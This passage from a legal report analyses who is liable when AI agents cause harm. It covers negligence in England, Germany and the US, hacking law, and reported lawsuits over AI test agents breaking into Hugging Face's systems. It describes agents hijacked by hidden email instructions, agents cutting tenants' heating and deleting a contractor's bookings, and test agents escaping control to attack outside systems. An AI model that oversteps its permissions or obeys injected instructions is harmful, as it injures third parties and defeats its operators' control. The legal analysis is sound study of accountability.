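Without vicarious liability, victims must show that the deployer itself was negligent, meaning that it owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a kind of loss for which courts award damages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent cannot owe a duty, so the duty must fall on someone else.

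The duty is straightforward in variant B, because a company that controls the heating in people's homes can foresee that turning it off in a cold spell may make them ill. Whittaker reports that the Taskforce considers a careless user of AI likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and takes the same view of the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The tenants could therefore also sue the software firm in negligence, since it sold the agent for managing property. They would have a weaker claim against the developer of the underlying model, which may not have foreseen that anyone would let its model control boilers.

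Variant A involves a stranger's crime, and English law imposes no general duty to prevent those. There are exceptions, but similar cases can have different outcomes. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left two horses unattended in a street, and they bolted when a boy threw a stone. The owners had to compensate a policeman who was hurt stopping them. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key inside, and a thief took it and killed a cyclist. The company was not liable. One difference is that horses in a busy street can cause an accident if merely startled, while someone has to choose to drive a parked minibus before it can do harm.

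An agent that reads strangers' emails and can switch off the heating in 300 flats seems closer to the horses. It is already running and reacts to what outsiders send, and a business that deploys one should know by now that some outsiders will send hidden instructions.

The Taskforce is more cautious. It accepts that someone who creates a "source of danger" may be liable when another person misuses it. But according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it calls such liability only "not impossible" for a developer that releases a dangerous system without suitable safeguards, and expects it to be rare. It compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for stabbings. A&O Shearman considers the comparison weaker than it looks, because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage. The firm also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which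 the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty to workers in Bangladesh after selling a ship that would probably end up in a dangerous scrapyard there.

The knife comparison fits a deployer even less well. A manufacturer gives up control when it sells a knife, but the manager keeps the agent running under its own account and can restrict or stop it. The manager fits the Taskforce's exception well, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, for anyone who "had the power to prevent the misuse" and should have used it.

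American courts can find a duty more easily where the defendant's own conduct created the risk. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole data on 62,000 current and former employees of a medical group. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to secure the data because it had collected and stored them on internet-connected computers, and that the theft, though a crime by others, did not remove this duty. The manager similarly created a risk by connecting one agent to both a public inbox and the boilers. Courts in other states may disagree.

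### What counts as reasonable care?

English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of preventing it. American judges sometimes write the comparison as an inequality, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

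Suppose setting a minimum temperature would cost the manager €200 a year. The tenants lost €80,000, so omitting the limit is careless if the yearly chance of such a loss exceeds 200 ÷ 80,000, or 0.25%. In the Gray Swan test, a single attack on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, three attacks a year would give about a 0.3% chance of the loss, if every successful attack led to a shutdown. Nobody will know the probability so precisely, and the manager could argue that few criminals would want to attack a heating system. But the limit costs so little that even a small probability of the loss justifies it.

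According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), courts will also consider industry guidance, expert evidence, how the company chose and tested its model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI for the job at all. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. The result can depend on how narrowly the court describes the failure. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agent would turn off all the heating that night, but a company that tells software to spend less on heating can predict that it may heat too little.

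The standard of care rises as companies learn more. Frankfurt Kurnit expects that deployments with little oversight, which may seem reasonable now, could later count as negligent. The standard rose within weeks in the case of the Hugging Face intrusion, which Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses together with the Taskforce's statement. In early June, OpenAI could have argued that such an attack was unheard of, but it could hardly have argued this after the alert of June 27. Hugging Face would still have to overcome the rules on financial loss.

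### Missing logs, hijackers and the autonomy defence

The tenants must show that they would have stayed warm if the manager had not been careless. This is simple if they complain that the system had no minimum temperature, since a working limit would have kept the heating on whatever caused the agent's command. It is harder if they complain that the manager chose a poor model, because a better one might have obeyed the same email. Experts could test the email repeatedly on both models, and the Taskforce expects such experiments to provide some of the missing evidence.

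A company may also be at a disadvantage in court if it caused gaps in the evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's breach of duty made the case difficult to prove. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would apply this to developers that should have recorded certain inputs and did not. Courts could treat a deployer without logs the same way.

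Where several companies contribute to one harm, the Taskforce suggests that it may be enough to prove a company made a "material contribution". Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe its example of two waste plants, one run by AI, whose combined discharges push a river's pollution over a threshold. The tenants would not need this rule, because the manager and the software firm could each have prevented the loss on its own.

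A crime can break the causal chain, leaving only the criminal liable, unless the defendant had a duty to guard against that crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left his client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole some jewellery. The decorator had to pay because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. Many American courts follow the same principle. If the manager had a duty to protect the tenants from hijacking, the hijacking is no excuse, so the parties in variant A will mostly argue about whether that duty existed and what it required.

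In variant B, the manager might argue that the agent's choice broke the chain of causation. Mandagere explains that the Taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The victim must still prove a breach of duty, so this is not strict liability.

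In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316 added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Defendants may still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was also at fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

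The section does not make anyone liable, so the tenants would still have to prove a lack of ordinary care under the state's general negligence rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its analysis of the bill. The forbidden defence is also hard to separate from the permitted ones. The manager could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the shutdown, and its best evidence for that might be how independently the agent behaved.

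### The contractor's lost business

English courts restrict claims for pure economic loss partly because one careless act can cost an unlimited number of businesses money. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that batch, but not the profit on four more batches it could not make during the power cut. The contractor's whole loss is of the same kind as the lost profit on those four batches.

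The contractor would find it difficult to argue that its deleted bookings were damaged property, because the Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that an electronic database is not tangible property that a person can possess. Alternatively, the contractor could argue that the manager had assumed responsibility for its bookings, which is the main ground on which English courts allow such claims, but accepting a login to make one's own bookings is much less of a commitment than promising to look after everyone else's.

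If either argument succeeded, a court could reduce the damages because the contractor had issued a login with such wide powers. The Taskforce considers such reductions more likely for commercial users than for private ones, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

American states also limit claims for financial loss but recognise different exceptions. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover income they had lost when residents moved away. Forty years earlier, in *J'Aire v. Gregory*, the court had let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays reduced its trade, because the work directly affected that particular restaurant. The contractor is more like the restaurant, because it is one identifiable business and the manager knew that the agent had access to its booking system. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court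 also allowed a claim for financial loss in *Dittman*, because the duty did not come from a contract. The contractor would have a plausible case in California or Pennsylvania.

### German fault law

With the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, national law still governs most fault-based claims in the EU. Under section 823(1) of Germany's Civil Code, anyone who unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right, intentionally or negligently, must pay damages. This covers the tenants. German courts also require anyone who creates or maintains a source of danger to take reasonable precautions, which can include precautions against foreseeable wrongdoing by outsiders. Liability that the Taskforce expects to be a rare exception in England is therefore close to the ordinary rule in Germany, which helps the tenants in variant A.

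The contractor's revenue is not on the list. German courts protect an established business as a similar right, but only against interference aimed at the business itself. They have rejected claims by factories that lost power when an excavator cut a cable. Deleting a company's appointments arguably interferes with its business more directly than cutting a cable does. Some courts have also treated erasing data as damage to the disk that stored it, but this would help the contractor only if it owned the disk.

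Section 831 comes closest to employer-style liability for agents. A business must pay for harm that its helper unlawfully causes while carrying out a task, unless the business proves that it chose and supervised the helper carefully or that the harm would have happened anyway. The helper need not have been at fault. The section was written for people, but some German scholars favour applying it to AI by analogy. The manager would then have to prove that it had been careful, and no court would have to decide whether software can be careless. If the manager proved its care, the tenants would still lose, whereas under English-style vicarious liability the manager's own care would not matter.

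Other member states have different rules. French law, for example, has no general bar on compensation for pure economic loss, so the contractor might have a stronger claim in France than in Germany.

### Suing over a breached robustness duty

A victim can sometimes base a civil claim on a breach of statute, but only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and waves washed the sheep overboard. The sheep's owner lost because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to protect sheep from the sea.

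Germany's rule on protective statutes, section 823(2) of the Civil Code, likewise covers only the kind of loss that the statute was meant to prevent, and the breach must be culpable. A tenant could fairly argue that the AI Act protects people's health. But a claim against the manager would have to rely on the deployer's duties in Article 26, which apply only if the agent is high-risk. The contractor would have the same problem as the owner of the sheep, because preventing lost business is not one of the Act's main aims.

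In England, a breach of statute is at most evidence of carelessness if Parliament did not intend to create a private claim. Many American states treat an unexcused breach as negligence in itself (negligence per se) if the statute was meant to protect that kind of victim from that kind of accident. Others treat the breach as evidence of negligence, and California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut it.

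An ordinary housing rule may help the tenants more than any AI law. New York City, for example, requires those in control of a residential building to keep flats at 68°F (20°C) or warmer on cold days during the heating season. The rule applies regardless of who or what turned off the heating. Because it is a city rule rather than a state statute, New York's courts would treat a breach as evidence of negligence, not conclusive proof.

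### Can the agent's logs decide who pays?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a way to divide responsibility between the user who gives an agent a task and the developer who built it. A court would find the harmful step in the logs and ask four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a recorded chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal with the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
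- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting outsiders?

If the step was an unauthorised means to the user's goal, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. The client chooses the result and the contractor chooses the method, for which the client is generally not liable. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would place responsibility mainly on the company that let the agent make such commitments without asking. If the agent instead pursued a goal that nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee on a frolic of his own. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

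In variant B, the logs would link the manager's spending target to both the shutdown and the cancellations, and the agent did not ask for confirmation before either. Under Yao's method, these are unauthorised means, and the "developer or deployer" who gave the agent such wide powers is liable. But the manager is both user and deployer, since it set the target and connected the agent to the boilers and the booking system. The method therefore does not settle how the manager and the software firm should share the loss.

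Another weakness in the comparison with independent contractors is that victims cannot sue an AI agent. Clients can escape liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead. The test could also favour users who give vague orders, because it bases liability on control over the method. Yao partly answers this by assigning a larger share of liability to users who knowingly grant blanket authority.

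None of Yao's four cases involves a hijacker. In variant A, no recorded chain would connect the shutdown with the manager's goals, so under Yao's method the shutdown seems to count as a frolic, which would release the manager from liability however recklessly it had set up the agent. This might not matter to the tenants if the software firm can pay, but the contractor would be worse off, because strict product liability normally excludes purely financial loss.

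Yao's proposed standard for developers is more useful. An agent would have to get confirmation before high-risk acts, disclose uncertainty, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. If logs were missing or selective, a court could presume against the company that controlled them, which would help victims who cannot inspect the system. A confirmation step would probably have prevented the harm in variant B and might have done so in variant A.

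### Claims against the property manager

The table assumes that the manager could easily have set a minimum temperature and did not.

| Claimant and variant | England | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants, variant A (hijacking) | Fairly good, if a court accepts a duty to guard against hijackers | Good | Good in some states |
| Tenants, variant B (unprompted misconduct) | Good | Good | Good |
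| Tenants, variant C (insider misuse) | Depends on the employee's motive or the manager's own carelessness | Fairly good, unless the order fell outside his job or the manager proves careful selection and supervision | Usually depends on whether the employee meant to serve the manager, or on the manager's own carelessness |
| Contractor, variants A and B | Weak | Arguable | Depends on the state |

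The contractor's claim in variant C is different because the employee caused the loss deliberately. German law gives damages for harm, including financial loss, that someone causes deliberately and in a way that offends public policy. English law has separate torts for some deliberate interference with business, and hacking law may also apply. If the employee cannot pay €400,000, a claim against him is worth little, and the contractor would also have to show that the manager is liable for him.

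The tenants' best argument in variant C may be that one person could affect so many homes. A spiteful caretaker working by hand would have to visit one boiler after another, and someone might notice. With the agent, he could turn off the heating in 300 flats with a single order. A court could reasonably expect a manager that gives an employee so much more power to require a second person's approval for a mass shutdown, even if the manager had no reason to distrust him.

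## Is a company guilty of hacking when its agent breaks into another's system?

A company is probably not guilty of hacking if its agent breaks into another company's system and nobody at the first company meant it to. The main hacking offences in the US, the UK and the EU require a person who intended the intrusion or knew it was unauthorised, so carelessness about what an agent might do is not enough. This requirement also affects victims, because American hacking law lets businesses sue for some financial losses that negligence and product liability usually don't cover. Two lawsuits in California and a bill in Congress are different attempts to hold AI companies responsible anyway.

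### What a prosecutor must prove in the United States

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Four of its offences could apply to agents:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information
- knowingly sending a program or command and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage
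- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness

Damage includes any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, so deleting the contractor's appointments would count. The employee in variant C and the attacker in variant A committed the second offence. None of the four offences fits variant B, because nobody meant the agent to delete anything.

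Congress chose a demanding standard of intent. A 1984 version of the law punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, and according to the Senate's report, the conduct or result must have been the person's "conscious objective". OpenAI's objective was to find out how well its models could hack test programs, and nobody has shown that anyone there wanted the models to enter Hugging Face's servers.

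Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the third offence might apply, because a company could be reckless if it gave a highly capable model hacking tasks, switched off the model's safeguards and left it some connection to the outside. But in this offence recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

The two cited cases are of limited help because both defendants intended to access the systems and misjudged what would happen next, whereas OpenAI denies that it intended its agents to get in at all. In 1988 Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread across university, government and military computers and disabled many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to do damage. He had, however, written the program to enter computers he had no right to use. In *Bowen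 v. Porsche Cars* (2021), Porsche meant to reach a customer's car with a remote software update, which allegedly damaged the car.

During hacking tests, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, two of which did not notice until Anthropic told them. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that some of the prompts had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic intended its models to attack the systems they found, but it mistook real systems for part of the test. Such a mistake should normally be a defence. Johnson reports that the Justice Department expects its prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

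Under US federal law, a corporation's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let prosecutors add together what different employees knew. Courts have been much more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind to find an intent that none of them had individually.

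### Would it be a crime if employees had done it?

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face intrusion. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

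The comparison with an employee fits what the agents did, but it assumes a human intent that is missing in their case. An employee who logs in with a stolen password knows what he is doing, and prosecutors can convict the company through him. Ohm told senators that autonomous systems are difficult for criminal laws that depend on human intent, and urged them to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

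Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these hacks under the current statute. Techdirt describes this as the general consensus and adds that the limited damage makes a prosecution even less likely. A June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to hack, but it does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

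Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose agents broke out could say in its defence that it had not known they could do this, but that after several incidents no company can. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified at the hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Given those figures, a company that repeated the test unchanged could be almost certain that some agents would attack someone, and criminal law often treats near certainty as knowledge.

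However, the CFAA's access offences require more than knowledge. A company that runs its agents despite expecting some to misbehave may be reckless, or even know what will happen, without aiming to break into a system. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points to the related doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding out. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Poor monitoring alone meets neither condition, but an order to stop reading the agents' logs might meet both.

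Kajunju's argument would be far stronger against a company that learned of a particular intrusion and let its agents continue. The alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June concerned OpenAI's own package store, and the company says it learned of the break-in only after the attack had ended.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts have considered the CFAA in a case where a company deliberately sent out its agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, which has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow such products in its store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway and declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts.

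On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order because Amazon was unlikely to win. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had used that tool to access Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine, and although the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the judges worried a broader reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

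The judges limited the decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, as McCarthy stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. On August 18, it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case has gone back to the lower court.

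The ruling does not help a deployer that wants to blame its agent. If an agent is a tool, the property manager is the one who enters the contractor's booking system, just as the customer entered Amazon's. The software firm's position depends on its product's design. The heating agent probably logs in to the contractor's system from the firm's servers, and Ropes & Gray expect that such direct contact could lead to a different result. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures, a service that combined people's social media accounts, liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, warns that providers will now have to guess how much they can do for users before a court treats them as the ones acting.

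Perplexity intended its agent to use Amazon's site but, on the court's reading, Perplexity itself did not access the site. In OpenAI's case, no customer was directing the agents, so OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person who accessed Hugging Face's servers, but nobody has shown that it intended to. At the June hearing in the Perplexity case, John Hinderaker, one of the judges, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia, but the court did not need to answer that harder question.

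### A valid login that opens too much

In the example, the agent used a login that the contractor had issued, rather than breaking into the contractor's system. The login happened to give access to other customers' appointments. American and English law differ on whether the agent's access was unauthorised.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because his login entitled him to use the database and his improper purpose made no difference. The Court asked whether the gates to that part of the computer were up or down, meaning whether he was allowed in at all. The manager would argue that the contractor had left every gate open. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can close a gate that the software leaves open, so if the contractor's terms limited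 the manager to its own bookings, the contractor could rely on them.

English law protects the contractor better. In a 1999 case, the House of Lords considered an American Express employee whose computer let her open any customer's account, though she had permission to open only those assigned to her. She opened others and passed on the details, which helped criminals to forge cards. The judges held that permission to use some data does not extend to similar data that the same login can reach. Cancelling strangers' appointments would therefore be unauthorised in England however badly the contractor had set up the login, although a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone had a guilty mind.

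### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not have any particular computer in mind. If a company released an agent to break into any system it could find, not knowing about the victim would therefore be no defence.

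Mishcon de Reya concludes in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the necessary intent was apparently missing in the July intrusion. The firm sees a possible gap in the law because the Act may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of serious harm.

Section 3 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act either with intent to impair a computer or its data or while reckless about whether the act will do so. Causing an act counts as doing it, so the section covers an employee who gives an agent the order. But the offender must also know that the act is unauthorised. In variant B, the manager may have been reckless about what the agent would do to the contractor's records, but nobody knew that the agent would touch them. Section 3ZA, which covers serious damage to such things as human welfare or the economy, also requires knowledge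 that the act is unauthorised. The CFAA likewise requires a guilty mind about the intrusion, even where recklessness about the damage is enough.

If the manager knew that the agent had started cancelling other people's appointments and left it running, a prosecutor would have a much better case. The prosecutor would also have to show that the manager was senior enough for the law to treat the manager's knowledge as the company's. The Act gives victims no right to sue, although a criminal court can order a convicted offender to pay compensation.

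### Poor supervision in the EU

Directive 2013/40 requires EU countries to criminalise illegal access to information systems and interference with systems or data. Each offence must be intentional and "without right". According to a recital, the directive does not impose criminal liability on, for instance, someone who does not know that access was unauthorised.

Article 10 makes a company liable when someone with a leading position in it commits an offence for its benefit. The company is also liable when poor supervision or control by such a leader allows "a person under its authority" to commit an offence for the company's benefit. Penalties must include fines, and countries may also ban a company from doing business or close it down.

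The second rule does not cover variant B, because an AI agent is not a person and cannot commit an offence, so the manager's poor supervision did not make one possible. The rule's other conditions fit, since the manager failed to control something that acted under its authority, and the deletions were meant to get it cheap repairs. In variant C, the rule applies only if the employee wanted to save the manager money. If he acted out of spite, he did not commit the offence for the manager's benefit.

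The EU could close this gap by making companies liable when poor supervision allows an AI system to do what would be an offence if a person did it intentionally. National legislatures can make this change before the EU does, because the directive sets only minimum rules. The change would help regulators more than victims, since the directive gives victims no claim for damages.

### LASST v. OpenAI

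Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, 2026. It alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 of the state's Penal Code in the Hugging Face intrusion. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, and does not ask for damages. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledges that the breach was serious.

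Section 502 is broader than the CFAA in two ways that help LASST. It covers a person who "causes" access as well as one who gains it, and it generally requires knowledge instead of intention. Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents is therefore stronger under Section 502. The argument is weakest for the July attack, which came first, and stronger for any later incidents, which may matter more to LASST because it wants to prevent future intrusions.

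In Amazon's case, the Ninth Circuit treated California's section 502 like the CFAA. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the judges accepted that the state law may define access more widely than the CFAA, but held that it still applies only to a person who causes the access. That ruling does not bind California's own courts, and OpenAI had no customer it could name as the person who caused the access. OpenAI also cannot argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously, because section 1714.46 of the Civil Code rules out that defence, but LASST would still have to prove what OpenAI knew.

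LASST may have more trouble showing that it can sue. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of a computer, program or data sue if a violation causes them damage or loss. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's. The threshold for loss is low, since the section expressly covers the cost of checking whether an intrusion altered anything. A Hugging Face customer that had to check its own files might qualify, but an advocacy group with no files there might not.

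The same section makes parents responsible for hacking by children in their custody. California's legislature therefore knew how to make one person responsible for another's hacking, but it has not made people responsible in the same way for hacking by software they run.

### People v. OpenAI

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. It avoids the problem of intent because it does not rest on hacking law.

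The complaint contains allegations that a court has yet to test. Some of them agree with what OpenAI has published, including that it switched off safeguards for its tests and missed early signs of trouble. Others go much further:

- OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but did not follow its own policies.
- Its agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases with health information.
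- OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

The allegation of 80 episodes, if true, supports the claim that the danger is continuing, which is important for a public nuisance. The figure alone does not show how many of those episodes reached anyone outside OpenAI.

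The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Judging by its published account, OpenAI will probably respond that the attack had no precedent. The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, its own staff made the connection after an internal alert.

The state's nuisance claim is the less conventional of the two. OpenAI can argue that a finished attack on one company did not interfere with any right of the public. The attorney general answers that unsafe tests endanger any computer connected to the internet. California courts have extended nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeals court held paint manufacturers responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous, and the companies later agreed to pay $305 million.

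### Who can sue, and what would they get?

The table shows who could act over an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

| Law | Who can act | Need to prove that someone meant or knew of the intrusion? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, criminal case | Federal prosecutors | Yes, intent | Fines, prison for individuals, restitution |
| CFAA, civil case | Anyone with damage or loss, usually of at least $5,000 in a year | Yes, intent | Compensation and court orders |
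| Section 502, civil case | Owner or lessee of the affected computer, program or data | Yes, knowledge | Compensation and court orders |
| Unfair competition law | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Generally no | Court orders; civil penalties in public cases |
| Public nuisance | Public authorities, and people with a special injury of their own | No | Orders to remove the danger |

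Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff for compensation. Its costs of investigating the attack and restoring its systems count as loss under the CFAA, so it would easily meet the $5,000 minimum. It has two years to sue under the CFAA and three under section 502, but either claim would face the same gap in the evidence about OpenAI's state of mind.

In variant C of the example, the CFAA would help the contractor because it covers some purely financial losses. The contractor could sue the employee, and some courts have let victims sue an employer for hacking by its staff in the course of their work. The contractor could recover the cost of restoring its calendar, but the statute compensates lost revenue only if it resulted from an "interruption of service". To recover the €400,000, the contractor would have to persuade a court that service was interrupted when the booking system lost its bookings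 but stayed online.

Penalties under the unfair competition law go to public funds. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded during the attack, the maximum would be about $42.5 million. A court might instead count misleading statements to customers, which could produce a much larger total.

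The court orders could matter more than the money. LASST wants an order that would only require OpenAI to stay out of other people's computers. That would add little to what the law already requires and would not help the company comply. An order prohibiting hacking tests on any machine with a route to the internet would protect outsiders better, and a judge could tell whether OpenAI had obeyed it. The attorney general is well placed to ask for such a specific order because abating a nuisance means removing its cause.

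### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of the September hearing. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley summed up the principle at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it", though the bill is more limited than that.

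The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and set separate liability tests for operators and developers (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator, roughly what this report calls a deployer, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

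The operator's test is hard to interpret, because recklessness is a state of mind and software does not have one. If operators must know that their agent will hack someone, the test adds little to existing law and leaves out variant B. If they need only knowingly run an agent and recklessly ignore the risk, the test would cover a company that kept using an agent after several break-ins. On either reading, the test might not cover the property manager unless someone had warned it that the agent was interfering with other customers' bookings.

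The developer's test is much stricter, since "should have known" is a negligence standard. Almost any leading model can now find and exploit software flaws, so developers could rarely deny that they should have known. Most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. The difference between the tests is odd for ordinary business agents, because the deployer chooses the permissions and can often prevent harm most easily. The difference would not have mattered in July, when OpenAI was both developer and operator.

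Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. At the hearing, Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing American companies would help China. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet tightly, would let its own agents operate unchecked. Bailey is unsure that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

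Criminalising carelessness is a more serious problem. Nobody has settled which safeguards are reasonable for an agent, so a developer could face prosecution because a jury later disagreed with its engineers. Hacking tests make this worse, since a developer has to remove some safeguards to find out what its model can do. A court would then have to accept that a sealed test environment can itself be a reasonable safeguard. Developers of openly published models object instead that users can remove any built-in protection. Limiting liability for carelessness to civil law would meet much of the objection to criminal penalties. Prison could remain for executives who knew that their agents were attacking someone and did nothing.

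### Would "reasonable safeguards" be a duty to outsiders?

For developers, the bill would come closer to a robustness duty owed to outsiders than any of the statutes in force. It is meant to protect the people whose computers an agent attacks, rather than the agent's owner. A developer would have to ask what reasonable measures would have kept the agent out of other people's systems, whether an outsider hijacked it, an employee misused it or nobody ordered the attack. Hugging Face would no longer need to find an OpenAI employee who wanted the intrusion.

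The duty would still be narrow. It concerns hacking, so it would not protect a tenant whose landlord's agent turned off the heating through the landlord's own controls. It might not protect the contractor either, if a court decided that an agent using a valid login had not hacked anything. The duty also appears to create liability after an attack, whereas Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a system to be secure before anyone sells it.

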